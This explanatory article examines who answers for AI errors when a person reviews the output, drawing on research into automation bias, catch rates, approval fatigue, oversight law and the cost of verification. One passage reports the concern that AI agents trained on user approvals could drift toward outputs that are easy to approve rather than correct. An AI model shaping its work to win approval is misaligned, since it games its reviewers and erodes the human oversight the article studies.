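# Who answers for an AI's mistakes when a person is supposed to check its work

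## What is the person in the loop supposed to do, and what makes them answerable?

A human in the loop is a person who must review or approve the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system before it takes effect. Examples include a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on a scan and a programmer who approves each command that a coding tool proposes to run. Their job is to catch the system's mistakes. Because they approved the output, other people can also ask them to answer for a mistake that gets through. But if they miss an error that they had little chance of finding, it is unclear whether they, their employer or the company that built the system should answer for it.

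*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea of a human in the loop to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises a consequential act, and to machine learning, where human feedback helps to train the model. An office worker who clicks "approve" on an AI draft has at least the first two of these jobs. They are different jobs, because a person can authorise something without being able to make it safe.

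### A memo with one false citation

Suppose a law firm uses an AI system to draft legal memos, and a client wants to know whether it can leave a lease early. The system drafts a nine-page memo that cites fourteen cases, one of which does not exist. That case, which has a plausible name, court and year, is a hallucination, meaning fabricated or false content that a model presents as fact. A lawyer reads the memo, finds the reasoning sound and clicks to approve it. The client relies on it and stops paying rent. The lawyer's click was the sign-off, the recorded act by which a reviewer approves an output and becomes answerable for it.

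At least four parties could have prevented this. The provider, which builds the system and offers it to others, could have made the software look up every citation in a case database before displaying it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work (here, the law firm), could have required someone to open each cited case before a memo went out. The manager who wanted six memos by noon could have asked for two. The reviewer, whom the firm expects to catch errors, could have searched for the case by name.

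Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains that when several people contribute to an outcome, it becomes difficult to determine who was responsible for what. That does not mean nobody was responsible, since many of them could have acted differently. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers and users should share oversight, but that at present it falls almost entirely on users. They say vendors and policymakers tell users to double-check outputs but give them few means of doing so.

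### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

To ask who is "responsible" for the false citation is to ask up to four things, and they can have different answers.

One question is who caused the mistake. The software generated the citation, the lawyer approved it, and the manager set a deadline that made a careful reading less likely. The client's request for a memo was also a cause, so identifying the causes doesn't by itself show who is to blame.

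Moral responsibility is about whether praise or blame would be appropriate. If the lawyer knew that the tool invents cases and skipped the check to get to lunch, most people would blame the lawyer. If the firm had falsely told the lawyer that a librarian had already verified every citation, most would blame someone else, even though the lawyer's click played the same causal role in both cases.

Accountability means having to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. The lawyer may face several forums over one memo, such as the client, the firm's partners and a professional regulator. A senior partner who never saw the memo and did nothing blameworthy may also have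 to explain it to the client and lose the account over it.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or accept a penalty for it. The firm might owe the client the unpaid rent even if everyone there behaved decently. Court sanctions against lawyers who file invented cases are also a form of liability. A provider that sold the tool knowing how often it fabricated cases might instead deserve blame but try to escape payment through a disclaimer in its licence. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, called this ownership without liability.

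Nissenbaum also saw a practical danger in equating accountability with liability. Once a search for liability finds someone to compensate the victim, the others involved may consider themselves free of responsibility. Accountability in her sense applies to everyone connected to the outcome. A firm that makes the reviewing lawyer bear the loss has settled who pays, but it hasn't reduced how often the software generates nonexistent cases.

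### Knowledge and influence

Moral responsibility usually requires that a person had enough control over what they did, and enough awareness of what they were doing and what might come of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) calls these the control condition and the epistemic condition. In *Moral responsibility for AI systems*, Beckers puts the control condition in causal terms, requiring that the action caused the outcome. Control and causation are not quite the same, since someone acting under duress can cause an outcome without having enough control, and some accounts list freedom of choice separately. For a reviewer, the practical questions are whether they could have changed the outcome and whether they were in a position to know that it needed changing.

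Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person needs four things to oversee an AI system effectively. The first is influence, or "causal power", the power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world. The second is knowledge, or "epistemic access", which means knowing enough about one's decision situation, though not necessarily everything. The third is self-control, which a badly sleep-deprived reviewer may lack, and the fourth is intentions that fit the role. On their account, a person with the first three is morally responsible, and a person with all four is also an effective overseer.

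The formula follows from how they define the terms, and they present it as one workable definition among several. Still, it is awkward for anyone who appoints a reviewer mainly to have someone to blame, because whatever takes away the reviewer's ability to catch errors (no time, no information, no real power to stop anything) also weakens the case for blaming them when an error gets through.

A reviewer can sign off on work without the knowledge needed to check it. The lawyer in the example may have no subscription to the database that would show the case is missing, or may be a property specialist approving a memo on tax. The false citation looks exactly like the thirteen true ones, so the lawyer would need information from outside the memo to spot it, however slowly they read.

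A reviewer can also know that something is wrong and be unable to act on it. The system may send the memo to the client after ten minutes whatever the lawyer does, or a rejected draft may go to a manager who releases it unread. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options" because the person only seems to influence the system, as with a stop button that does not work. They distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive. A lawyer who could hold the memo back, but would irritate a partner by doing so, has a real option. It is harder to say how bad the consequences must be before an option stops being real, and a good deal of workplace blame depends on the answer.

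Designers can supply or withhold both conditions, knowledge and influence. When oversight exists mainly to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes, *Don't blame me*, a 2026 paper on human oversight, recommends interfaces that help overseers understand the situation and leave them a meaningful choice. It adds that limited knowledge and influence may matter less when the main purpose is to improve performance.

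Ignorance is not always an excuse, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who presses a wall button believing it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John had ignored a sign above the button warning about the treadmill, most philosophers would hold that his ignorance was itself blameworthy and did not excuse him, at least not fully. The philosopher Holly Smith calls the earlier failure a "benighting act", an act that causes a person's own later ignorance. A lawyer who has the database open on the next screen but does not search it seems to be in much the same position as John if he ignored the sign.

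Michael Zimmerman and others argue that even this goes too far. If blame requires awareness, they reason, then it also requires awareness during the earlier act that led to the ignorance. The lawyer must have realised, when skipping the search, that skipping it was wrong and might leave a false citation in place. Many careless people don't realise this, so on this view they are blameless. Critics find that far too lenient. Someone who forgets a baby's allergy and feeds the baby the wrong food seems blameworthy even though the allergy never crossed their mind. The view would also let people escape blame by choosing not to think about the risks.

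A related dispute, which bears more directly on reviewers, is whether a person must foresee the specific harm or only harm of that general kind. The lawyer had no idea that this citation was false, but a lawyer who knows that such systems sometimes invent cases has the general belief. If that is enough, a standing warning about hallucinations largely satisfies the knowledge condition. The warning does seem to create a duty to check, but it counts for much less against a lawyer who can't check because they have no access to a database.

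### Approving, monitoring and reviewing in aggregate

How much knowledge and influence a reviewer needs depends on their position in the process. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It consists of monitoring, which means observing the system and comparing it with a benchmark, and intervening, which ranges from correcting one output to retraining the system. The law firm could organise this work in at least three ways.

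A lawyer could approve every memo before it goes out. This gives the lawyer plenty of influence, but it takes time and expertise to review every draft, including the large majority that may be fine. The strain grows when the system is an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out many steps or actions with little human direction, and requests permission as it goes. Mitchell and colleagues describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

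The firm could instead let memos go out by default while a lawyer watches the queue and steps in on exceptions, an arrangement often called human on the loop. If the lawyer does nothing, errors go through. The lawyer has to stay alert for long stretches, which people do poorly, and be able to stop a memo before the client reads it. Above all, the lawyer needs cues that something is wrong. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task and ask whether the relevant cues are available and whether the person notices them and interprets them correctly. A well-formed false citation contains no such cue unless another tool flags it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong, or to miss what it did not flag, is a hazard both here and in case-by-case approval.

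The third possibility is to review results in aggregate. For example, someone might check every citation in fifty memos each month and find invented ones in three. This comes too late to help the client with the lease. But a lawyer who finds one false citation may blame bad luck, while three such memos in fifty point to a fault in the tool or in how the firm uses it. The reviewer needs good records, a sensible way of sampling and enough authority to change the software or the firm's rules. The lawyer at the approval screen rarely has that authority. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, and they add a compliance layer in which officers enforce regulations and contracts.

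A firm can use these together, and one person can serve in more than one of them. For example, a lawyer might correct a citation and also report it to whoever maintains the tool. But adding people can diffuse responsibility. Gaube and colleagues wrote out the roles in a hiring process and found that this could happen between two formally designated overseers. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), advises more formal and robust oversight where a decision puts people's rights and freedoms at high risk, and lighter approaches elsewhere.

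The choice also changes what a person can fairly answer for. A lawyer who approved the memo has vouched for it, but one who only watched the queue and never opened the memo has vouched, at most, for having watched the queue.

### Trust and reliance

In all these arrangements the reviewer has to decide how far to depend on the system. Trust is the expectation that the system will do the task well, and reliance is acting on its output. A lawyer who distrusts the tool may sign anyway because six memos are due by noon, while a colleague who admires it may still open every case.

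Calibrated trust means relying on a system only as much as its reliability on the task at hand warrants. The same tool may summarise a lease accurately but invent the cases it cites, so a well-calibrated lawyer would skim the summary and look up all fourteen cases. A reviewer who rejects every draft lets no errors through, but also gets no benefit from the tool.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the title phrase for a human operator who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. The operator protects the technological system by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

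One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened to release pressure, both as planned, but the valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup water could not get through because someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier. Amid many alarms, the control room operators concluded that there was too much water in the system, so they shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

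The operators' decision made the accident worse, and Elish does not deny it, but she focuses on what they could see. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout and misled them. Plant managers had known about the clogging for weeks and chose not to shut the reactor down. Yet two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission did describe systemic problems, but it also wrote that the equipment was good enough that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. "Human" in such sentences nearly always meant the operators, not the people who designed the control room or ran the plant.

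Elish studies a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so her cases show that blame can shift to the nearest operator, but not how often it does. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when the press blamed the computer after the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients. Elish notes that by the time the story broke, months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault. Her subject is public perception of blame, which may influence legal liability but is separate from it.

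The operators at Three Mile Island were acting within minutes on a misleading reading, while the lawyer with the false citation could have looked up the case in an ordinary database. It is not obviously wrong to blame a lawyer who had the database and the time to use it. But the lawyer's position becomes more like the operators' if the firm cancels the database subscription or doubles the number of memos due by noon, while keeping the same approval button.

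## Can reviewers catch the errors they are asked to catch?

Whether it is fair to blame the lawyer who approved the false citation depends partly on how likely a competent lawyer was to find it. Researchers have studied this problem in other jobs, mostly medical, by showing people a mix of right and wrong outputs and recording which they accept. The basic measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer detects. In one large experiment, the catch rate ranged from about four in five for simple copying errors to less than one in three for errors that took some understanding to notice.

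A high catch rate is not enough on its own, since it also matters how often the reviewer overrules outputs that were right.

### Following wrong advice

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual psychological names for two forms of automation bias. Adopting a wrong suggestion is a commission error, and overlooking a problem that the system did not flag is an omission error. A lawyer who accepts an invented case because the software cited it makes a commission error. If the lawyer also used a tool that highlights doubtful citations, and missed a false one because it was not highlighted, that would be an omission error.

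The clearest measurement of commission errors comes from breast imaging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. The radiologists also saw a suggested category beside each image. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

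When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for the inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for the moderately experienced and 45.5% for the very experienced, so even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the medical evidence, Sánchez (2026) points out that products in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

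Doctors might resist bad advice better when it comes as a written diagnosis with reasons they can dispute. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, tested this in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a model now well behind the current ones. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. Participants could ignore the recommendations, but about 70% in both groups consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

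The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. Half of the cases contained no planted error, so these averages presumably understate how much the errors reduced accuracy in the cases that had them.

The age of the model matters less here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the trial measures how doctors respond to bad advice rather than how often a model gives it. A 2026 follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, planted errors in the same way in recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Among its 72 physicians, those who also saw estimates of the recommendations' accuracy scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not, which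 suggests that the second group was still accepting bad advice. Sánchez notes that the Pakistani trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the 20-hour course may have helped, but physicians who took it were still misled by the errors.

People seem to defer to any adviser they take to be competent, so some of this deference may have little to do with machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases.

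They can also move part of the way towards a wrong answer without accepting it outright. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 pieces of microscope images. The experts did this alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. Researchers often measure the pull of such advice with a quantity called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

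If an expert first estimates 30%, the AI estimates 50% and the expert settles on 40%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was about 0.3 in earlier research on advice of all kinds. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate, and that its influence grew when experts were short of time.

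Overall, the AI's help made the pathologists more accurate. But they abandoned a correct judgement they had made alone for wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% reported in other medical fields. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7% is not directly comparable with the higher rates in the mammography results, because Rosbach and colleagues counted only right answers that turned wrong, while Dratsch and colleagues counted every wrong rating that followed a wrong suggestion.

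### Missing what the system did not flag

The evidence on omission errors is thinner. In a study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the median reader detected 71% when working alone and 39% when working with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at these cancers less often and more briefly when they used the AI.

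The study had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of images with many AI errors. Still, the result is a warning for any workplace where software highlights the risky parts of a document, because the reviewer may assume the unhighlighted parts are fine.

### Which errors people find

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the worker had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same task. They scored the workers' answers on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

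The workers caught 82% of typos, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, such as one for the wrong year. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules about which emissions count, although the rules were printed at the bottom of every screen. They spent almost as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), so the wrong ones did not generally make them pause.

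These were not specialists, and an emissions accountant would surely have done better on the conceptual errors. But the pattern fits the law firm. A lawyer with the cited case open can catch a misquoted sentence by comparing the two texts. It is much harder to notice that a real case does not support the argument built on it, particularly for the property specialist approving a memo on tax. A 2026 article on medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites research with a similar implication, that people defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to check independently.

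Some errors can't be seen in any single output. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates for 16 occupations with the help of a simulated AI. The study controlled the quality of the résumés and used names and affinity groups to signal whether a candidate was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, people chose candidates from all groups at equal rates. When the AI favored one group, people favored that group too, up to 90% of the time. Under some conditions, the advice swayed even people who considered it poor or unimportant.

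A manager who approves one of these recommendations has no obvious reason to object, because the candidate is qualified and the fault is in the pattern across hundreds of choices.

The same thing has happened with a real product. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez explains that clinicians see one alert at a time and cannot judge from that how well a model performs across a population. Only someone reviewing the results in aggregate could have caught the error.

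### Bonuses, responsibility and attitude

An employer whose reviewers miss errors may try to give them a stronger reason to look. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no consistent effect. It may have been too small or too unlikely to matter, but the researchers also suggest that people were already doing their best and that the task was hard.

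The experiment also varied how much effort it took to flag an error. Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the rest only had to mark it. Those who had to type flagged fewer figures and let more errors through. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66% before statistical adjustment, and no clear difference after it). Whether that trade is acceptable depends on the work. In a hospital, a missed error may do far more harm than a needless query.

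A person's attitude to AI best predicted their performance. About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on automation a week earlier, and the more sceptical among them were more accurate and missed fewer errors. This is a correlation, so making reviewers suspicious might not improve their work. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures. Suspicion helped here because four of the seven figures were wrong, but if only two outputs in a hundred were wrong, the same attitude would produce mostly false alarms.

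Making reviewers answerable for the result may not help any more than a bonus does. Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this in the winter of 2025–26 with 96 licensed physicians, 24 in each of four groups. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, then saw a diagnosis from GPT-5.2 and could revise their own if the two differed. Final accuracy was 59.6% among physicians who had read a statement that they bore full responsibility and 59.2% among those who had read no such statement.

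A third group read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers. Their accuracy was 49.6%, a drop that chance could explain, but their confidence also predicted clearly less well whether they were right. The most accurate group, at 71.7%, got reminders of responsibility when they and the AI disagreed.

The groups were small, so full responsibility could still raise or lower accuracy by several points. Reading on a screen that you are responsible is also very different from facing a lawsuit. Still, the experiment is some evidence against the idea that naming a responsible person is itself a safety measure.

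### Rare errors and long monitoring

Mistakes were common in the experiments with planted errors. They made up 30% of the mammography suggestions after the first ten, and at least half of the cases in the Pakistani trial and in the tables that Beck and colleagues scored. Many workplace tools are wrong much less often, which is good for the client or patient but makes each remaining error harder to catch.

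Part of the reason is that false alarms outnumber justified flags when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of wrong outputs and mistakenly flags 5% of right ones. If 300 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, the reviewer raises 240 justified flags and 35 false alarms. If only 10 in 1,000 are wrong, the same reviewer raises 8 justified flags and about 50 false alarms, so about six in seven flags are mistaken. A sensible reviewer will then start to flag less, and the catch rate will fall. They will also see so few real errors that they get little practice at recognising them.

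Reviewers also have trouble staying attentive. According to Mitchell and colleagues, routine decisions encourage fast, habitual thinking, and people do not easily switch to slow, critical thinking in the middle of a task. People who only watch a system work also lose track of what it is doing, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. When the system fails, they must first work out what it was doing. Fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads reduce vigilance further. A lawyer who has approved two hundred sound memos is therefore poorly prepared to catch an error in the next one.

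The experimental results are hard to apply to ordinary work, partly because the experiments lasted hours at most and a reviewer's job lasts years. Real stakes might make people more careful than they are in an online study. But frequent errors give people a reason to stay alert, so experiments with many errors may overstate how reliably a reviewer would catch them when they are rare.

### Agents and the loss of skill

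Over those years the reviewer may also get worse at the underlying work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation: as a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and becomes less able to step in when the machine fails.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make this worse, a view they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper is based on other people's research and includes no new experiment.

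The argument is that an agent's users have to finish their own task while judging whether each proposed step is safe, and the agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can read them. This leads to approval fatigue and a reliance on shortcuts. In one cited study, experienced programmers overseeing coding agents assumed that an agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Both assumptions are usually convenient but sometimes false. Users also have fewer occasions to look for evidence or work through a problem themselves, so they lose the skills they would need to spot a bad step.

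Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of a good output and may use it in training. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training could push agents towards outputs that are easy to approve. This is plausible, but they present it as a potential danger, not an observed one.

Direct evidence of lost skill is scarce. Sánchez found only one study of it in medicine, from four endoscopy centres in Poland. It compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced AI assistance. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, a change in the mix of patients or in the season could account for some of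 the drop.

One objection to Mitchell and colleagues is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as they happen. They also say that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The difference between results and actions is real, but any claim about whether people will adjust is a forecast. The evidence so far comes largely from self-reports and older kinds of automation.

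Another objection is that better agents will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that flexible systems will always fail sometimes. That is probably true, but a falling catch rate doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Suppose an agent's error rate drops from 10% to 1% while its reviewer's catch rate drops from 80% to 20%. The errors that get through fall from 2% of outputs to 0.8%, so the clients are better off. But for every 500 outputs that carry the reviewer's name, the reviewer now catches one error and misses four.

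### What oversight policies assume

Many laws rely on the reviewer anyway. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasise officials' discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice. Seven go further and call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

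Green argues that these policies assume abilities that people mostly lack. A rule against solely automated decisions does nothing where a person already makes the final decision, as is usual in criminal justice and child welfare. Elsewhere, an agency can satisfy the wording by adding an official who approves everything. Giving that official real discretion may not help either, because people are poor at judging which algorithmic outputs to trust, following inaccurate recommendations and discounting accurate ones. Some laws let people ask for human review of an automated decision that harmed them, but the review comes after the harm, and many people don't know they can ask.

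Green also objects to how the assumption is used to justify algorithms. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses one to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and it defended the tool partly by saying that its workers were willing to use their own discretion. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of a risk score in criminal sentencing on the understanding that judges would use discretion about it. If discretion doesn't correct the errors, such assurances create a false sense of security and take pressure off the people who built and adopted the tool. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that here the policy puts the person in place before anything has gone wrong.

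Green wrote before language models were common at work, and much of the evidence concerned predictions such as risk scores. Risk scores may be especially hard to review, since nobody can look up whether a particular defendant will reoffend. The general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms reliably is too strong for tasks where a reviewer can compare the output with a source, as the catch rates for copied emissions figures show. It is much more defensible for the kinds of decisions that Green's policies mostly concern.

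### Gains from working with AI

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from large medical trials. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported reading. Sánchez reports that AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings, which can indicate missed cases, were no more frequent with AI support. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, software that pointed out possible growths raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

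These trials measure how well a clinician and a system perform together. If the system is right often enough, the team can do better overall even if the clinician often follows its mistakes. Sánchez suggests that the results were good because the software pointed to a particular spot, which the clinician could inspect immediately. Checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the pattern in the emissions experiment.

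Doctors can also gain from AI in diagnosis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians written cases to work on with a version of GPT-4 customised for joint diagnosis. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the cases contained no planted errors. Physicians who used only conventional resources scored 75%. Those who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own scored 85%, and those who saw it afterwards scored 82%. The AI alone averaged 87%.

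When physicians answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI therefore corrected the doctors much more often than it misled them, which happened in about 8% of cases. Its analysis was also less independent than it appeared, so a reviewer who is reassured when the AI agrees may only be seeing their own opinion repeated. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's own diagnoses 48% of the time if the physician had entered them first, but only 3% of the time if the AI had gone first.

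### Overruling a correct output

Reviewers can also trust a system too little. Sánchez describes an earlier trial with the same cases, in which 50 physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not establish why access to GPT-4 helped so little.

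Radiology provides more direct evidence. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, summarises a study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard in which 227 radiologists interpreted chest X-rays. The AI model outperformed 78% of them on one standard measure, yet its help did not make them more accurate on average. The researchers attributed this to automation neglect, meaning that the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight.

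As AI systems improve, a disagreement between the system and an expert becomes more likely to be the expert's mistake. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The best AI agent, running GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the final answers right. Two of the questions turned out to leave a convention unspecified, so the grading key allows for each choice the agents made.

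*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes more serious faults in a well-known test. Experts re-examined 98 of its physics questions on which the grader had rejected a model's answers. They traced 86 of the rejections to errors in the test itself, 4 to the grader and only 8 to the model. A test's answer key is like a reviewer's own belief about the right answer, although grading a test differs from reviewing work in an office.

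Suppose an AI is right 98% of the time, a reviewer working alone is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the reviewer overrules the AI whenever they disagree, then over 1,000 questions the reviewer will fix 18 of the AI's 20 errors and introduce 98 new ones.

A reviewer who doubts an AI's output can check it against something other than their own opinion. A lawyer who thinks a citation looks odd can search for the case, but a physicist who disagrees with an AI's calculation may have to spend the day redoing it.

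## When does checking an AI's work cost more than it saves?

Verification cost is the time, skill and access a person needs to find out whether an AI's output is right, as when a lawyer looks up an odd citation or a physicist redoes a calculation. If that cost is high, or if missed errors have serious consequences, the person who has to check the tool's work may be better off without it, even if the tool is almost always right.

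### A tool that is right 98% of the time

Suppose a memo takes a lawyer 60 minutes to write without AI. With an AI tool, the lawyer spends 5 minutes on the prompt and 20 minutes checking the draft. That saves 35 minutes, worth about $117 at $200 an hour.

The lawyer has to weigh this against the errors that get through. Their expected cost depends on the error rate (p), the catch rate (d), the loss from each missed error (L) and the share of that loss that falls on the lawyer (s):

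expected loss to the lawyer = s × p × (1 − d) × L

The tool is worth using if the time it saves is worth more than the expected loss from errors the lawyer misses. Suppose 2% of drafts contain a serious error, the lawyer catches 70% of those, and each missed error costs the lawyer $50,000. Then 0.6% of memos go out with a serious error, and the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.3 × $50,000, or $300 per memo. A careful lawyer would decline the tool if it saved less than $300 worth of time per memo, even though 98% of its drafts have no serious error.

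If the lawyer bears only a quarter of the loss, their expected loss falls to $75 and they accept, even though the tool is no better than before. The lawyer gains $42 per memo, but the other $225 of expected loss falls on the client, the firm or an insurer, so everyone together is $183 worse off.

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this conflict more generally. A worker decides whether to delegate a task to an AI and how hard to check the result, but the employer has its own gains and losses from the outcome. They show that delegation can benefit the worker and harm the employer even if the worker judges the tool's reliability correctly. Penalties can bring the worker's and employer's interests closer together. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-written briefs because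 court sanctions have made skipping the check more expensive than doing it.

### When people make mistakes too

The example so far leaves out errors in memos written by hand. If 0.4% of those memos go out with an equally serious error, writing by hand carries an expected loss of $200. The tool then adds only $100 to the expected loss of a lawyer who bears all of it. That is less than the $117 the tool saves, so it is now worth using.

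The margin is small. If the error rate by hand were 0.3%, the tool would add $150 to the cost, and the lawyer should again decline to use it. Few firms are likely to know their error rate this precisely.

The loss from a missed error is also hard to estimate, so Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how large that loss would have to be to cancel out the time the tool saves. This break-even loss is the time saved divided by the increase in the rate of missed errors. For the memo, that is 35 minutes divided by 0.2 percentage points, or about 290 hours of the lawyer's time, worth roughly $58,000.

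Lijo applies this to an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task the researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% were right. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right. The tool saved 11.5 minutes per task but added about 24 wrong answers per hundred, so it saved time overall only if someone could later correct a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

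### How long to check

The 20 minutes of checking were also an assumption, and the lawyer could check for longer and catch more. Lijo models this with a formula from the theory of search:

d = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here V is the number of minutes spent checking and κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Each extra minute finds a little less than the one before, so the reviewer should stop when another minute costs more than the loss it is likely to prevent. The best checking time is then:

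V = κ × ln(p ÷ t), where t = κ ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing a caught one)

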